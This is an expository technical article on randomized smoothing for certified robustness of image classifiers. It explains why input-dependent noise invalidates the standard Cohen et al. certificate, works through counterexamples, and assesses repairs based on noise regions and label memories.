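# Randomized smoothing with input-dependent noise: why the standard certificate fails and how it can be repaired

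## What a smoothing certificate promises, and why one noise level is a poor fit

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, into one whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs each copy through the network and takes a vote over the labels. The standard method uses the same noise strength for every input. Input-dependent smoothing chooses the strength for each input, which should give better results but violates an assumption behind the standard guarantee.

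The small changes are adversarial perturbations. A network that labels clean photographs well can fail when someone deliberately makes slight changes to the pixels. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input within a small distance of the original that the model labels differently. In one of its examples, adding noise too faint to see makes a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers have proposed many defences that withstood the attacks known at the time, but stronger attacks later broke many of them. Some researchers therefore turned to certification, which means proving mathematically, for a given input, that no perturbation below a given size changes the label. Because smoothing treats the network as a black box, it works on large networks, which most certification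 methods cannot handle.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the ordinary network the base classifier, f. Its input x has d coordinates, for an image the colour values of all its pixels, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Smoothing adds to every coordinate an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often on these noisy copies:

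g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Write p_A for the probability of the most likely class under the noise and p_B for that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

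Here R is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which maps a probability back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Suppose σ = 0.5, and f returns "dog" on 99% of the noisy copies and "cat" on the other 1%. Then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixel values by 8 steps each. If the split is 80% "dog" and 20% "cat", the radius drops to 0.42. The formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) whenever p_B = 1 − p_A, as in both cases here.

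The theorem needs no assumption about the size, architecture or training of f. It is also tight, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with exactly these values of p_A and p_B has a smoothed version that changes its prediction. Certifying a larger radius at the same noise level therefore requires raising p_A, lowering p_B or using more information about f.

The certificate guarantees that g's prediction stays the same within the certified radius, not that the prediction is correct. If f labels nearly all noisy copies of a dog image "cat", then g labels the image "cat" with a large certified radius. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy at radius R, which is the share of test inputs that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least R.

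### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly when f is a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure draws 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the label f assigns most often as the candidate for the top class. It then draws n fresh copies, 100,000 in their main experiments, and counts how many f assigns to that class. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound, which lies below the true p_A with probability at least 1 − α. It substitutes this bound for p_A and one minus the bound for p_B. The procedure returns the class and the radius if the bound exceeds one half, and abstains otherwise.

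With their setting of α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. Certifying a single image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

For moderate probabilities, using a bound instead of the exact probability reduces the certified radius only slightly. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives worked values for σ = 1 and n = 100,000. When 80% of the copies agree, the certified radius is 0.83, compared with 0.84 if 80% were the exact probability. At 99% agreement, it is 2.29 instead of 2.33.

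Sampling error reduces the certified radius much more when p_A is close to 1. Suppose all n copies receive the same label. The true p_A could still be slightly below 1, because a class with probability p is returned in all n trials with probability pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = α, or p = α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 that is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. So no input can receive a radius above roughly 3.81σ (Cohen and colleagues round it to 4σ), even if f returned the same class everywhere and the true radius were infinite. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ.

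### What a single noise level costs

The cap on the certified radius makes low noise a poor choice for certifying robustness to large perturbations. With 100,000 samples, the cap is 0.46 for σ = 0.12, 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) illustrate the problem with a base classifier that has a flat decision boundary. The true radius then equals the distance from the input to the boundary, whatever the noise level. With σ = 1, the certified radius matches that distance up to roughly 4 and then stops growing. The certificate therefore underestimates robustness most for the inputs farthest from the boundary, which are the most robust. On a plot of certified accuracy against radius, the curve drops sharply at the cap, which Súkeník and colleagues call a "waterfall".

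Raising σ increases the radius at which certified accuracy drops sharply, but lowers accuracy at nearly all smaller radii. The figures below are Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for one pretrained classifier at three fixed noise levels, in per cent.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
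| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

These runs used 10,000 samples per image, which caps the certified radius near 3.2σ and explains the zeros. No row is best at every radius. Certifying any images at radius 2 requires σ = 1.0, which lowers standard accuracy (the radius 0 column) by almost 39 points compared with σ = 0.25. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. Their classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% standard accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. To certify even 12% of images at radius 3, they needed σ = 1.0, and standard accuracy fell to 44%.

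Much of the lost accuracy comes from abstentions. Heavy noise spreads the votes over many classes, and when the leading class's share falls below one half, the procedure abstains even if that class is correct. Súkeník and colleagues broke down the results of Cohen and colleagues' method and found that accuracy fell from 81.4% at σ = 0.12 to 47.2% at σ = 1.0, with abstentions making up about 25 of those 34 points. Estimating p_B separately, instead of setting it to one minus the bound on p_A, would avoid many of these abstentions, as would using more samples for the classification step.

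The rest is harder to avoid because it comes from geometry. In d dimensions, Gaussian noise typically lands about σ√d from its starting point. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so at σ = 0.5 the noisy copies lie about 28 units from the original. If the region that f labels "cat" is bounded, more and more copies of a cat picture land outside it as σ grows. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proved that such bounded regions shrink in the smoothed classifier and eventually vanish. In Súkeník and colleagues' restatement of the result, a class whose only region fits inside a ball of radius ρ has disappeared by the time σ reaches ρ√K/√d, where K is the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 and a ball of radius 10, that is σ ≈ 0.57, well within the range people use. Regions inside a narrow cone also shrink.

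As noise increases, accuracy falls more for some classes than for others. At σ = 0.12, Mohapatra and colleagues measured 67% accuracy on cats, the worst class, and 92% on automobiles, the best. At σ = 1.0, accuracy was 22% on cats and 68% on ships, by then the best class. They had already applied the usual remedy, training each base classifier on images with the same amount of noise.

Their averages also show that more noise does not always increase robustness. Over the whole test set, with misclassified images counted as zero, the mean certified radius rose from 0.28 at σ = 0.12 to 0.51 at σ = 0.5, then fell to 0.32 at σ = 3. Among correctly classified images alone, it kept rising with σ, from 0.34 to 1.80.

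### The best noise level differs between images

The trade-off across a whole test set also exists for each image. The certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and p_A usually falls as σ rises. Suppose f classifies 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25, 90% at σ = 0.5 and 55% at σ = 1.0. Ignoring sampling error, the radii are 0.58, 0.64 and 0.13. The middle level is best for this image, but an image with other percentages may have its optimum at a different level.

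*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) explains this geometrically. An image far from any decision boundary keeps nearly all its votes under heavy noise, so a larger σ enlarges its radius. When an image is close to a boundary, the same noise pushes many copies across it, which shrinks the radius and, in the worst case, makes g return the wrong label.

They search for the best noise level σ for each image by gradient ascent on the estimated radius, holding the predicted class fixed. For one of the two images they display, the search settled on σ = 0.368, below the fixed setting of 0.5. For the other, it settled on 0.423, above the fixed setting of 0.25.

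The two displayed images are only an illustration, but Sun and colleagues provide broader evidence. They kept one pretrained classifier fixed and found the σ that gives the largest certified radius for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. This σ varied substantially from image to image. It depends on both the image and the classifier, so a different network would yield a different spread. It also may not give the right label, because the formula gives a confident wrong prediction as large a radius as an equally confident correct one.

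Súkeník and colleagues tested how much a well-chosen noise level for each input could help on a two-dimensional toy problem, where the two classes are sectors of a disc and one sector is very thin. They compared a constant σ = 0.6 with a level that varied from point to point but had the same average. The varying level was small near the tip of the thin sector, where it correctly classified points that constant smoothing had misclassified. It was large far from the boundary, and the waterfall disappeared. The dataset suits the idea unusually well, so the result shows that a gain is possible but not how large it would be on real images.

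### What the proof assumes

The argument behind the radius is short. In the two-class case with a fixed perturbation δ, we know that f returns class A with probability at least p_A when the noisy copies come from N(x, σ²I), the Gaussian centred on the clean input. We need to show that f still returns A more than half the time when the copies come from N(x + δ, σ²I), the Gaussian centred on the perturbed input.

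Since f could be anything consistent with p_A, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst-case classifier: among all base classifiers with that p_A, the one that returns A least often at x + δ. An argument in the style of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, identifies it. The worst-case classifier gives up class A at the points that are likeliest under the second Gaussian relative to the first. When both Gaussians have the same σ, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst-case classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Under it, the probability of class A at the perturbed input is

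Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which exceeds one half exactly when the length of δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). That is the certified radius.

The two Gaussians in this argument differ only in their centres. Cohen and colleagues state that the noise level "does not change with the input x". Later generalisations keep this condition. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) allows the noise to differ from pixel to pixel, but its theorem still uses the same noise distribution for the clean and perturbed inputs. A radius computed at x with noise level σ is therefore a guarantee about a classifier that smooths x + δ with the same σ.

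## Where the proof breaks when each input gets its own noise

Two early methods gave each input its own noise by searching for the σ that maximizes the radius formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) at the input x, then running Cohen and colleagues' procedure with that σ and reporting the radius it returned. These radii apply to a different classifier from the one that makes the predictions.

### Choosing the noise that maximises the radius

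In the first version of their paper, Alfarra and colleagues search for each input's σ by gradient ascent. Estimating p_A from votes at every step would take too many noisy copies, so they use the average of the network's class scores instead, which they can estimate from a few copies. They start at the σ of the training noise and take K steps with a step size of 0.0001. In most of their experiments, they draw a single noisy copy per step. They then certify at the final σ exactly as Cohen and colleagues would.

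Without retraining the base classifier, Alfarra and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. Accuracy also kept rising with K, especially at large radii, which they took as a sign that better optimisers would help further. But the search maximises only the radius at x and does not keep the noise levels of neighbouring inputs close together, so a longer search can also drive those levels further apart.

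Chen, Kong and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar search in *Insta-RS*. According to Súkeník and colleagues, it starts from several noise levels, moves σ² up or down in fixed steps while the estimated radius grows, and keeps the best result. It draws 500 noisy copies per estimate, which makes the search steadier, but like the previous search it puts the resulting σ into the standard formula. Súkeník and colleagues also suspect that it skips the lower confidence bound on p_A, which would be a separate mistake. The first author withdrew the *Insta-RS* preprint in September 2021.

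### The step that fails

We write g(z; s) for the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of an input z at noise level s. A noise function σ(·) assigns a noise level to every possible input, including attacked ones. The deployed classifier recomputes this level for each input it receives, so its answer at z is g(z; σ(z)).

Now apply Cohen and colleagues' theorem at x with noise level σ(x). For every perturbation δ shorter than R, it gives

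g(x + δ; σ(x)) = g(x; σ(x)).

A certificate for the deployed classifier needs something else:

g(x + δ; σ(x + δ)) = g(x; σ(x)).

The two equations differ only in their left-hand sides, and the error is to prove the first and report the second. This is easy to miss because the procedure draws all its samples at x, where the two classifiers agree by construction. They can disagree only at the perturbed inputs.

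The attacker chooses δ, which now both moves the centre of the noise and changes its width through σ(x + δ). The theorem limits only the effect of moving the centre. An attacker who cannot change the outcome of the vote at noise level σ(x) may still be able to choose a δ for which the outcome changes at noise level σ(x + δ).

Alfarra and colleagues' search draws fresh noise at every step, so two runs on the same image can end at different values of σ even without an attack. Unless the implementation fixes the random numbers, σ(x) is not a function of x, and it is unclear which classifier the certificate covers.

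A small correction to the radius formula cannot repair the proof, because the derivation compares two Gaussians of equal width. Equal widths give the worst-case classifier a flat boundary. With unequal widths, the boundary is curved and the formula no longer follows. Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson, in *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks*, also state that replacing σ with σ(x) in the standard formula does not give a valid radius. They call the *Insta-RS* radii mathematically invalid for the classifier used at test time.

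### A disc that breaks the certificate

Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier returns class 1 inside the disc of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 elsewhere. The input to certify is the point (50, 0), far outside the disc.

At that point a larger σ always increases the radius formula. Hardly any noisy copies hit the small disc, however wide the noise, so p_A stays close to 1 while σ grows. The formula has no maximum, and the search stops only when it runs out of steps. Suppose it stops at σ = 20. The probability that a noisy copy lands in the disc is approximately the disc's area times the Gaussian density at distance 50:

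p_B ≈ (1/(2 × 20²)) × exp(−50²/(2 × 20²)) = 0.00125 × 0.0439 ≈ 0.000055.

So p_A ≈ 0.999945, Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≈ 3.87, and the radius is 20 × 3.87, or about 77. The certificate still fails when p_A is estimated from samples. With 100,000 copies, about five would land in the disc, and the lower confidence bound would give a radius of about 72. In both cases, the certified ball contains the origin, which is 50 away.

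At the origin, the share of copies inside the disc is exactly 1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)). Suppose the search starts there at σ = 0.25, one of the starting values in Alfarra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. The formula gives a radius of 0.85 at σ = 0.25 and 0.90 at σ = 0.2, so the search lowers σ, and the answer stays class 1.

| Input | Noise level σ | Copies inside the disc | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
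| (50, 0) | 20 | 0.0055% | class 0 |
| origin | 20 | 0.125% | class 0 |
| origin | 0.25 | 99.97% | class 1 |

The theorem covers the comparison between the first two rows, where the predicted class is the same. The deployed classifier follows the first and third rows, and its prediction changes well inside the "certified" radius. The disc disappears from the smoothed classifier under heavy noise and reappears under light noise. At the origin, the smoothed classifier predicts class 1 when σ is below about 0.85 and class 0 when it is above.

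Súkeník and colleagues concede that the example is "a bit 'extreme'". A noise level of 20 would overwhelm any image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. But the same failure occurs at a much smaller scale. With the input at (2, 0) and the search again starting at σ = 0.25, the formula gives a radius of about 1.09 at σ = 0.5, 1.39 at σ = 1 and 2.90 at σ = 2, so the search again moves upwards. At σ = 2, the certified ball contains the origin, where the answer is still class 1.

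The example depends on the search being local. At the origin, too, the formula grows without limit once σ is large enough for class 0 to win, so an exact maximiser, or a search that started at a large σ, would return class 0 at both points. That would remove the contradiction, but only because the classifier would never predict class 1. Súkeník and colleagues list such wrong labels as a second defect of maximising the radius.

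### False, unproved, or true of another classifier

Critics of these methods usually call the certificates "invalid", a word that covers three different situations.

A certificate is false if the deployed classifier gives a different answer somewhere inside the reported radius. The radius of 77 at (50, 0) is false because the origin lies within it and the classifier gives a different answer there. To show that a certificate for a real image is false, one must produce a perturbed image within the radius and run the deployed classifier on it to confirm that the answer changes.

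A certificate is unproved if nobody has such a witness but the argument for the radius does not cover the deployed classifier. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet radii that Alfarra and colleagues first reported are unproved, as are those in *Insta-RS*. Many of them may well be true, since a network whose answer hardly depends on σ would keep its label even if the noise level changed abruptly between inputs. But an unproved radius offers no more protection than an uncertified defence that no known attack has broken.

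Some unproved radii cannot be certified by any proof that uses only p_A. Súkeník and colleagues show that if two inputs use sufficiently different noise levels, some base classifier with the observed p_A changes its answer between them. For images, a difference of a few per cent can be enough. The search in *Insta-RS* multiplies a base variance by a factor between 1 and 16, and when that factor moves in steps of 1, neighbouring noise levels differ by at least 3%. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that the *Insta-RS* results are "scientifically invalid". That is a fair judgement of the proof, but it does not show that any particular image has an adversarial example inside its radius.

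The radius of 77 at (50, 0) would be correct if the classifier used σ = 20 for every input. It would even be an underestimate, because that classifier returns class 0 everywhere. Likewise, each radius from the per-input searches is correct, up to the usual sampling error, for a different classifier that uses the σ chosen for that one image on every input.

Sun and colleagues prove that the standard radius remains valid for the deployed classifier if σ is constant throughout the certified ball, because then σ(x + δ) = σ(x) and the two equations above coincide. The early methods lacked any argument that their searches kept σ constant within the ball, or a proof that did not require it. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a later version of their paper and added a memory of earlier inputs to address it.

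### Can the noise be fixed from the clean input?

Hong and colleagues agree that the clean and the attacked input must share the same noise, but they say their method, UCAN, meets this condition by design. In its most adaptive version, small neural networks take the image as input and output a noise level and an offset for every pixel, where the offset is a fixed amount added to the pixel along with the noise. UCAN computes the noise levels and offsets from the clean image at certification time and keeps them the same for every perturbation.

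Their theorem defines the classifier's answer at x + δ as the class that f returns most often on

x + δ + μ(x) + σ(x)ε,

where μ(x) is the offset and each coordinate of the noise ε has its own scale. Under that definition the result follows from the standard theorem by stretching each coordinate. The proof they give for the per-input case mishandles the offset, but the proof of their general theorem gets it right, so the theorem stands. It is a theorem about g(x + δ; σ(x)), the left-hand side of the first equation above.

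Hong and colleagues add that randomized smoothing always depends on the clean input, because p_A comes from noise around x. In standard smoothing, however, only the certified radius depends on the clean input. The classifier g is a single function that anyone can evaluate at any point without knowing which image was certified. In UCAN, the clean image also determines the classifier. Certifying 10,000 test images therefore involves 10,000 frozen classifiers, each used to certify one image, and any single classifier need not have the certified accuracy computed across all of them.

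The defender receives an image z, which may be clean or may be x + δ for some x the defender has never seen. To use the classifier in the theorem, the defender needs x to compute σ(x) and μ(x), but a defender who had x could classify it directly and ignore z.

The defender can compute the noise from z, as UCAN's published prediction algorithm does. The algorithm takes an input, runs the noise generator on it, adds the noise and counts votes. It does not take the clean original as a separate input. On an attacked image, the generator therefore computes the noise parameters from the attacked pixels, giving σ(x + δ) and μ(x + δ), and the theorem no longer applies.

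The defender could also store the noise parameters of certified images and reuse them for nearby inputs. Hong and colleagues consider it an advantage that UCAN does not need such a store. But the store lets a defender apply the noise chosen for x to x + δ. Without the store or an equivalent, the proof still assumes the same noise for every perturbation, but nothing ensures this in practice.

The certificate would apply as written in one setting, where a trusted sender computes σ(x) and μ(x) and transmits them over a channel that the attacker cannot tamper with, while the image travels over one that the attacker can. The receiver could then run exactly the classifier in the theorem. There seems to be little reason to do this, since the sender could use the secure channel to transmit the label.

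The theorem does not restrict how the offset μ(x) depends on x. Suppose an undefended network classifies the clean image, and the offset then turns that image into a stored picture of the predicted class that f labels correctly even under heavy noise. The theorem certifies a large radius for every image that the undefended network classifies correctly. At deployment, however, an attacker only has to fool the undefended network, which then selects a stored picture of the wrong class. The system is therefore as fragile as one with no defence, even though it meets every condition of the theorem.

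There is no evidence that UCAN's trained generator behaves like this, but its output range would allow it. In the experiments, its outputs lie between −1 and 1, which is enough to turn almost any image with pixel values between 0 and 1 into almost any other. Hong and colleagues also observe that it produces large offsets to compensate for high noise levels.

UCAN's large gains come from its per-input version, whose certificates are true of the frozen classifiers but unproved for the prediction algorithm. On CIFAR-10, UCAN reports 65% certified accuracy at radius 2.25, against 23% for the best earlier method in its comparison, which is the source of the paper's headline improvement of 182.6%. Several of the earlier methods use one noise level for all inputs, so their figures are guarantees about a classifier that someone can deploy. UCAN also has versions that use the same noise pattern for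 every image, and for these the proof covers the deployed classifier. Of these, the version that learns its pattern from the whole dataset improved certified accuracy at a given radius only modestly, and the hand-designed patterns lowered it on CIFAR-10.

### Questions to put to a paper or its code

The fault usually shows up in a few places, and a reader can check most of them without following the whole proof.

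- Which noise level appears beside x + δ in the theorem? If it is σ(x), there must be a separate argument that σ(x + δ) is equal to it, or a bound on the difference that enters the radius. A sentence declaring the noise "fixed" is not such an argument.
- What does the prediction function receive? If certification and prediction each compute σ from their own input, the noise can change under attack. If prediction expects σ as an argument, find out where the caller gets it when an unfamiliar image arrives.
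- Does the same image always get the same σ? Running the search twice with different random seeds settles this in minutes.
- Would the proof still work with an absurd noise function, such as one that reads the correct label off the clean image and encodes it in the noise? If so, it cannot be a proof about a system that sees only the attacked image.
- Can an attack change the deployed answer inside the radius? The attack has to recompute σ for every candidate image, and it should target the search or generator as well as f. One changed label, confirmed with enough samples at both points to rule out sampling error, makes the certificate false. If the attack finds none, the certificate is still unproved.

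## Repair by remembering earlier inputs

One way to repair a per-input certificate is to record the inputs already processed and make later answers agree with that record. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2021) record noise levels, while Alfarra and colleagues record labels. The radius still depends on the smoothing theorem when noise levels are stored, but hardly depends on it when labels are stored.

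### Storing noise levels

*Pretrain-to-Finetune Adversarial Training via Sample-wise Randomized Smoothing*, by Wang and colleagues, divides the input space into "robust regions" and smooths every input in a region with that region's noise level, σ. Sun and colleagues describe the regions as balls that the method allocates and stores as it answers queries. Each certified ball must lie within a single region.

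Inside a region, σ(x + δ) = σ(x), so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the deployed classifier. The certified radius is the smaller of the standard radius and the distance to the edge of the region. Suppose a region has radius 2.0 and a new input arrives 1.5 from its centre. If the standard formula gives 0.9 at this input, the certified radius is 0.5, the distance to the edge. The classifier must also use the region's σ for this input, even if a search would have chosen a better one.

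After ordinary pretraining, the method finds a roughly optimal noise level for each training image and fine-tunes the base classifier on images with that much noise added. Súkeník and colleagues report that it could outperform the leading methods of its time, mainly on CIFAR-10, but they judge that it takes a lot of computation in both training and testing.

### Storing labels

Alfarra and colleagues added their memory in the version of their paper published in 2022. Each entry holds an input, its label and its certified ball, but no noise level. The search still chooses a new σ for every query. The memory constrains only the label, although Sun and colleagues list it with Wang and colleagues' regions as a way to keep σ constant around an input.

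For a new input, the classifier runs the search and then the standard certification procedure, which gives a provisional label and radius R. It then compares the ball of radius R around the new input with every stored ball. Let D be the distance between the new input and a stored input, and let S be the stored radius. The two balls overlap if D is less than R + S, and there are three cases.

- **The labels agree.** The new input keeps its label and its full radius.
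- **The labels differ and the new input is inside the stored ball.** The new input takes the stored label. Its radius becomes R or S − D, whichever is smaller, so that the new ball fits inside the stored one.
- **The labels differ and the new input is outside the stored ball.** The new input keeps its label, but its radius shrinks to D − S, so that the balls only touch.

These rules ensure that balls with different labels never overlap. Relabelling an input preserves this property because its new ball lies inside a stored ball that already did not overlap any ball with a different label.

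Suppose the classifier labels a point a as A with radius 1.0, and a point b, at distance 0.8 from a, as B with radius 0.5. If a arrives first, b lies inside a's ball, so the classifier relabels b as A and gives it a radius of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. If b arrives first, a lies outside b's ball but the two balls overlap, so a keeps its label and its radius falls to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

| Order of arrival | Result for a | Result for b |
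|---|---|---|
| a, then b | A, radius 1.0 | A, radius 0.2 |
| b, then a | A, radius 0.3 | B, radius 0.5 |

In the first row, smoothing provides no support for b's new label. The provisional radius of 0.5 was evidence for label B, and b is labeled A only because a came first. The code in Alfarra and colleagues' appendix drops R from the second case and assigns S − D. This is equally sound because the stored ball already determines every later answer inside it.

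The memory also removes the contradiction in the disc example, where the point (50, 0) received class 0 with a radius of about 77 and the origin received class 1. If (50, 0) arrives first, the classifier relabels the origin as class 0 because it lies inside the ball around (50, 0). This makes the certificate at (50, 0) true but the answer at the origin worse, since the base classifier returns class 1 there. If the origin arrives first, it keeps class 1 with a radius of about 0.9, and the radius at (50, 0) falls to about 49.1.

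Later work extended the memory to regions of other shapes. ANCER (Eiras and colleagues, 2021) optimises a separate noise level for each coordinate of each input. Its certified region for Euclidean perturbations is therefore an ellipsoid, which can extend further in directions where the classifier is more stable. The memory works on the same principle, but checking for a clash is harder, because comparing one distance with two radii is no longer enough to determine whether two ellipsoids overlap. RANCER (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) also allows the regions to tilt away from the coordinate axes. It still needs a memory, because its noise also differs between inputs.

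### What the guarantee covers

If the classifier processes queries one at a time and records every answer in a single memory, no answer it gives during a session, before or after it issues a certificate, contradicts that certificate. Later inputs inside a certified ball receive its label, and each new ball shrinks to avoid earlier answers with other labels. In this sense, Alfarra and colleagues are right that their classifier is certifiable by construction.

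The guarantee does not depend on p_A or on the failure probability α. If an unlucky sample makes a radius far too large, a standard certificate would be false, but the memory still forces later answers inside the ball to agree.

However, the guarantee is of little use for an attacked image whose original the classifier has never seen. A certified accuracy of 50% at radius 0.5 normally means that the classifier will correctly classify about half of new images from the same source, even if an attacker alters them by up to 0.5 before the classifier sees them. This holds for standard smoothing because g is one fixed function, so it does not matter whether anyone ever submits the clean image.

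With a memory, the order in which inputs arrive matters. If the attacked image x + δ arrives first, no ball around x exists yet. The classifier uses σ(x + δ), may return a wrong label, and stores that label. The radius it would have computed at x offers no protection. Wang and colleagues' regions have the same weakness, because the method creates the region around x only when x arrives. Their certificate applies the smoothing theorem correctly, but only to the classifier as it is once that region exists.

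An earlier photograph of the same object does not help much either. Sensor noise might independently shift each colour value in two photographs of a motionless scene by about one brightness step out of 255. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, the photographs would then be a little over 2 apart in Euclidean distance, which is more than the radius of most certified balls in this literature. The second photograph, attacked or not, would therefore usually fall outside the ball around the first.

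The guarantee is useful where the defender registers the original before an attacker can alter it, as in an upload filter with a database of known images. A small change to a registered image would not change its label. But this protection would come from looking up the nearest stored image, which works with any classifier.

### Order of arrival as an attack route

Súkeník and colleagues object that dependence on the order of inputs makes a new kind of attack possible. They do not demonstrate such an attack, but the example with a and b shows how it would work. Suppose a is a clean image and b is an altered copy that the attacker submits first. The clean image then gets a radius of only 0.3. If b's radius were 0.9 instead of 0.5, a would lie inside b's ball, and the classifier would mislabel the clean image for as long as the memory lasts.

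The attacker needs to know the victim's image well enough to submit an input within a certified radius of it. This is hard for a new photograph but easy for a widely shared picture or a standard document. The attacker also needs two nearby inputs whose provisional certificates conflict. With one noise level for all inputs, correct certificates with different labels can never overlap, because g would have to return both labels at any point in the overlap. Input-dependent noise makes such conflicts possible, and the memory resolves them in favour of whichever input arrived first.

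Súkeník and colleagues also argue that a fair comparison should use the worst certified accuracy over all orderings of the test set. This would not change Alfarra and colleagues' results. The provisional labels and balls do not depend on the order, and the memory changes a result only when two balls with different labels overlap. Alfarra and colleagues found no such overlap in their test images, so every ordering gives the same figures. The objection does apply in deployment, where an attacker can add their own queries.

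### Restarts, storage and separate devices

A certificate from a memory-based classifier is valid only while the memory is kept. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition camera at the entrance to a high-security building. If the system restarts with an empty memory, an attacker can exploit contradictions between its new answers and those from the previous session. Saving the memory to disk avoids this, but it also preserves every wrong label. If the operator later installs a better network, keeping the old balls would overrule some of its correct answers, and deleting them would invalidate the old certificates. Standard certificates also become invalid when the network is replaced, but they remain valid after a restart.

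Storage grows with every query. An uncompressed colour image of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes, so classifying 30 camera frames a second would add about 16 gigabytes an hour. Súkeník and colleagues mention autonomous driving as a case where this could be a serious burden.

The extra computation is a smaller problem. Certifying one image at this size with 100,000 noisy copies and a ResNet-50, the network in Alfarra and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, takes roughly 400 trillion multiplications. Comparing the image with one stored image takes about 150,000, so the comparisons would require as much computation as the certification only once more than two billion images were stored.

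Coordinating the queries is harder. Two nearby inputs that arrive together could receive conflicting certificates unless the classifier finishes one before it answers the other. Sun and colleagues note that this prevents parallel inference in Wang and colleagues' method. Separate devices would also need to coordinate. Súkeník and colleagues imagine many phones that run the same classifier with separate memories. One phone could certify an image while another returns a different label for an altered copy well inside the certified radius. To avoid this, the phones would have to share one memory and put their queries in a single order before answering. Standard smoothing needs no such coordination, because a certificate for a fixed f and σ holds on every device.

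### The gains, and a memory that never acted

The gains that Alfarra and colleagues reported at radius 0.5 extend to most other radii. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for base classifiers trained on images with Gaussian noise. All results use Cohen and colleagues' sampling settings.

| Dataset and noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 79.9 | 40.1 | 20.2 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
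| CIFAR-10, per input | 77.2 | 47.8 | 27.6 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, fixed | 66.6 | 49.0 | 37.4 | 27.8 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet, per input | 67.8 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 30.4 | 23.4 |

The gains also appeared with stronger training methods. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.1% for SmoothAdv, which trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier, and from 43.6% to 52.3% for MACER, which trains for larger certified radii. When Alfarra and colleagues also used per-input noise in training, the classifiers in the table improved further at radius 0.5, to 50.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.4% on ImageNet.

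The comparison slightly favours the per-input method. For fixed noise, each entry in the table is the best result at that radius among three noise levels. For per-input noise, it is the best among three trained classifiers and several numbers of search steps, which gave more chances of a high value. The results in a row may come from different classifiers. These were strong results in 2022, but Sun and colleagues have since reported higher certified accuracy than earlier input-dependent methods at most radii.

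Alfarra and colleagues found no overlap between the certified balls of differently labelled inputs in any of these experiments, so the memory never had to change a label or shorten a radius. They suggest three reasons. Images in high-dimensional spaces are very far apart compared with the radii that smoothing can certify. When two images are close, the classifier usually gives them the same label. The chosen noise levels are also moderate, at most about 1, which with their sample size keeps every radius below about 4.

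The experiments never used the code that resolves clashes, so every reported radius is exactly what the standard formula gave, and deleting the memory would leave the table unchanged. The improvement measures how much the search enlarges the formula's output. It does not measure how much the memory might reduce accuracy or radius in a busier system, because it reduced neither on these test sets. Anyone who reuses the clash-resolving code should test it on constructed examples.

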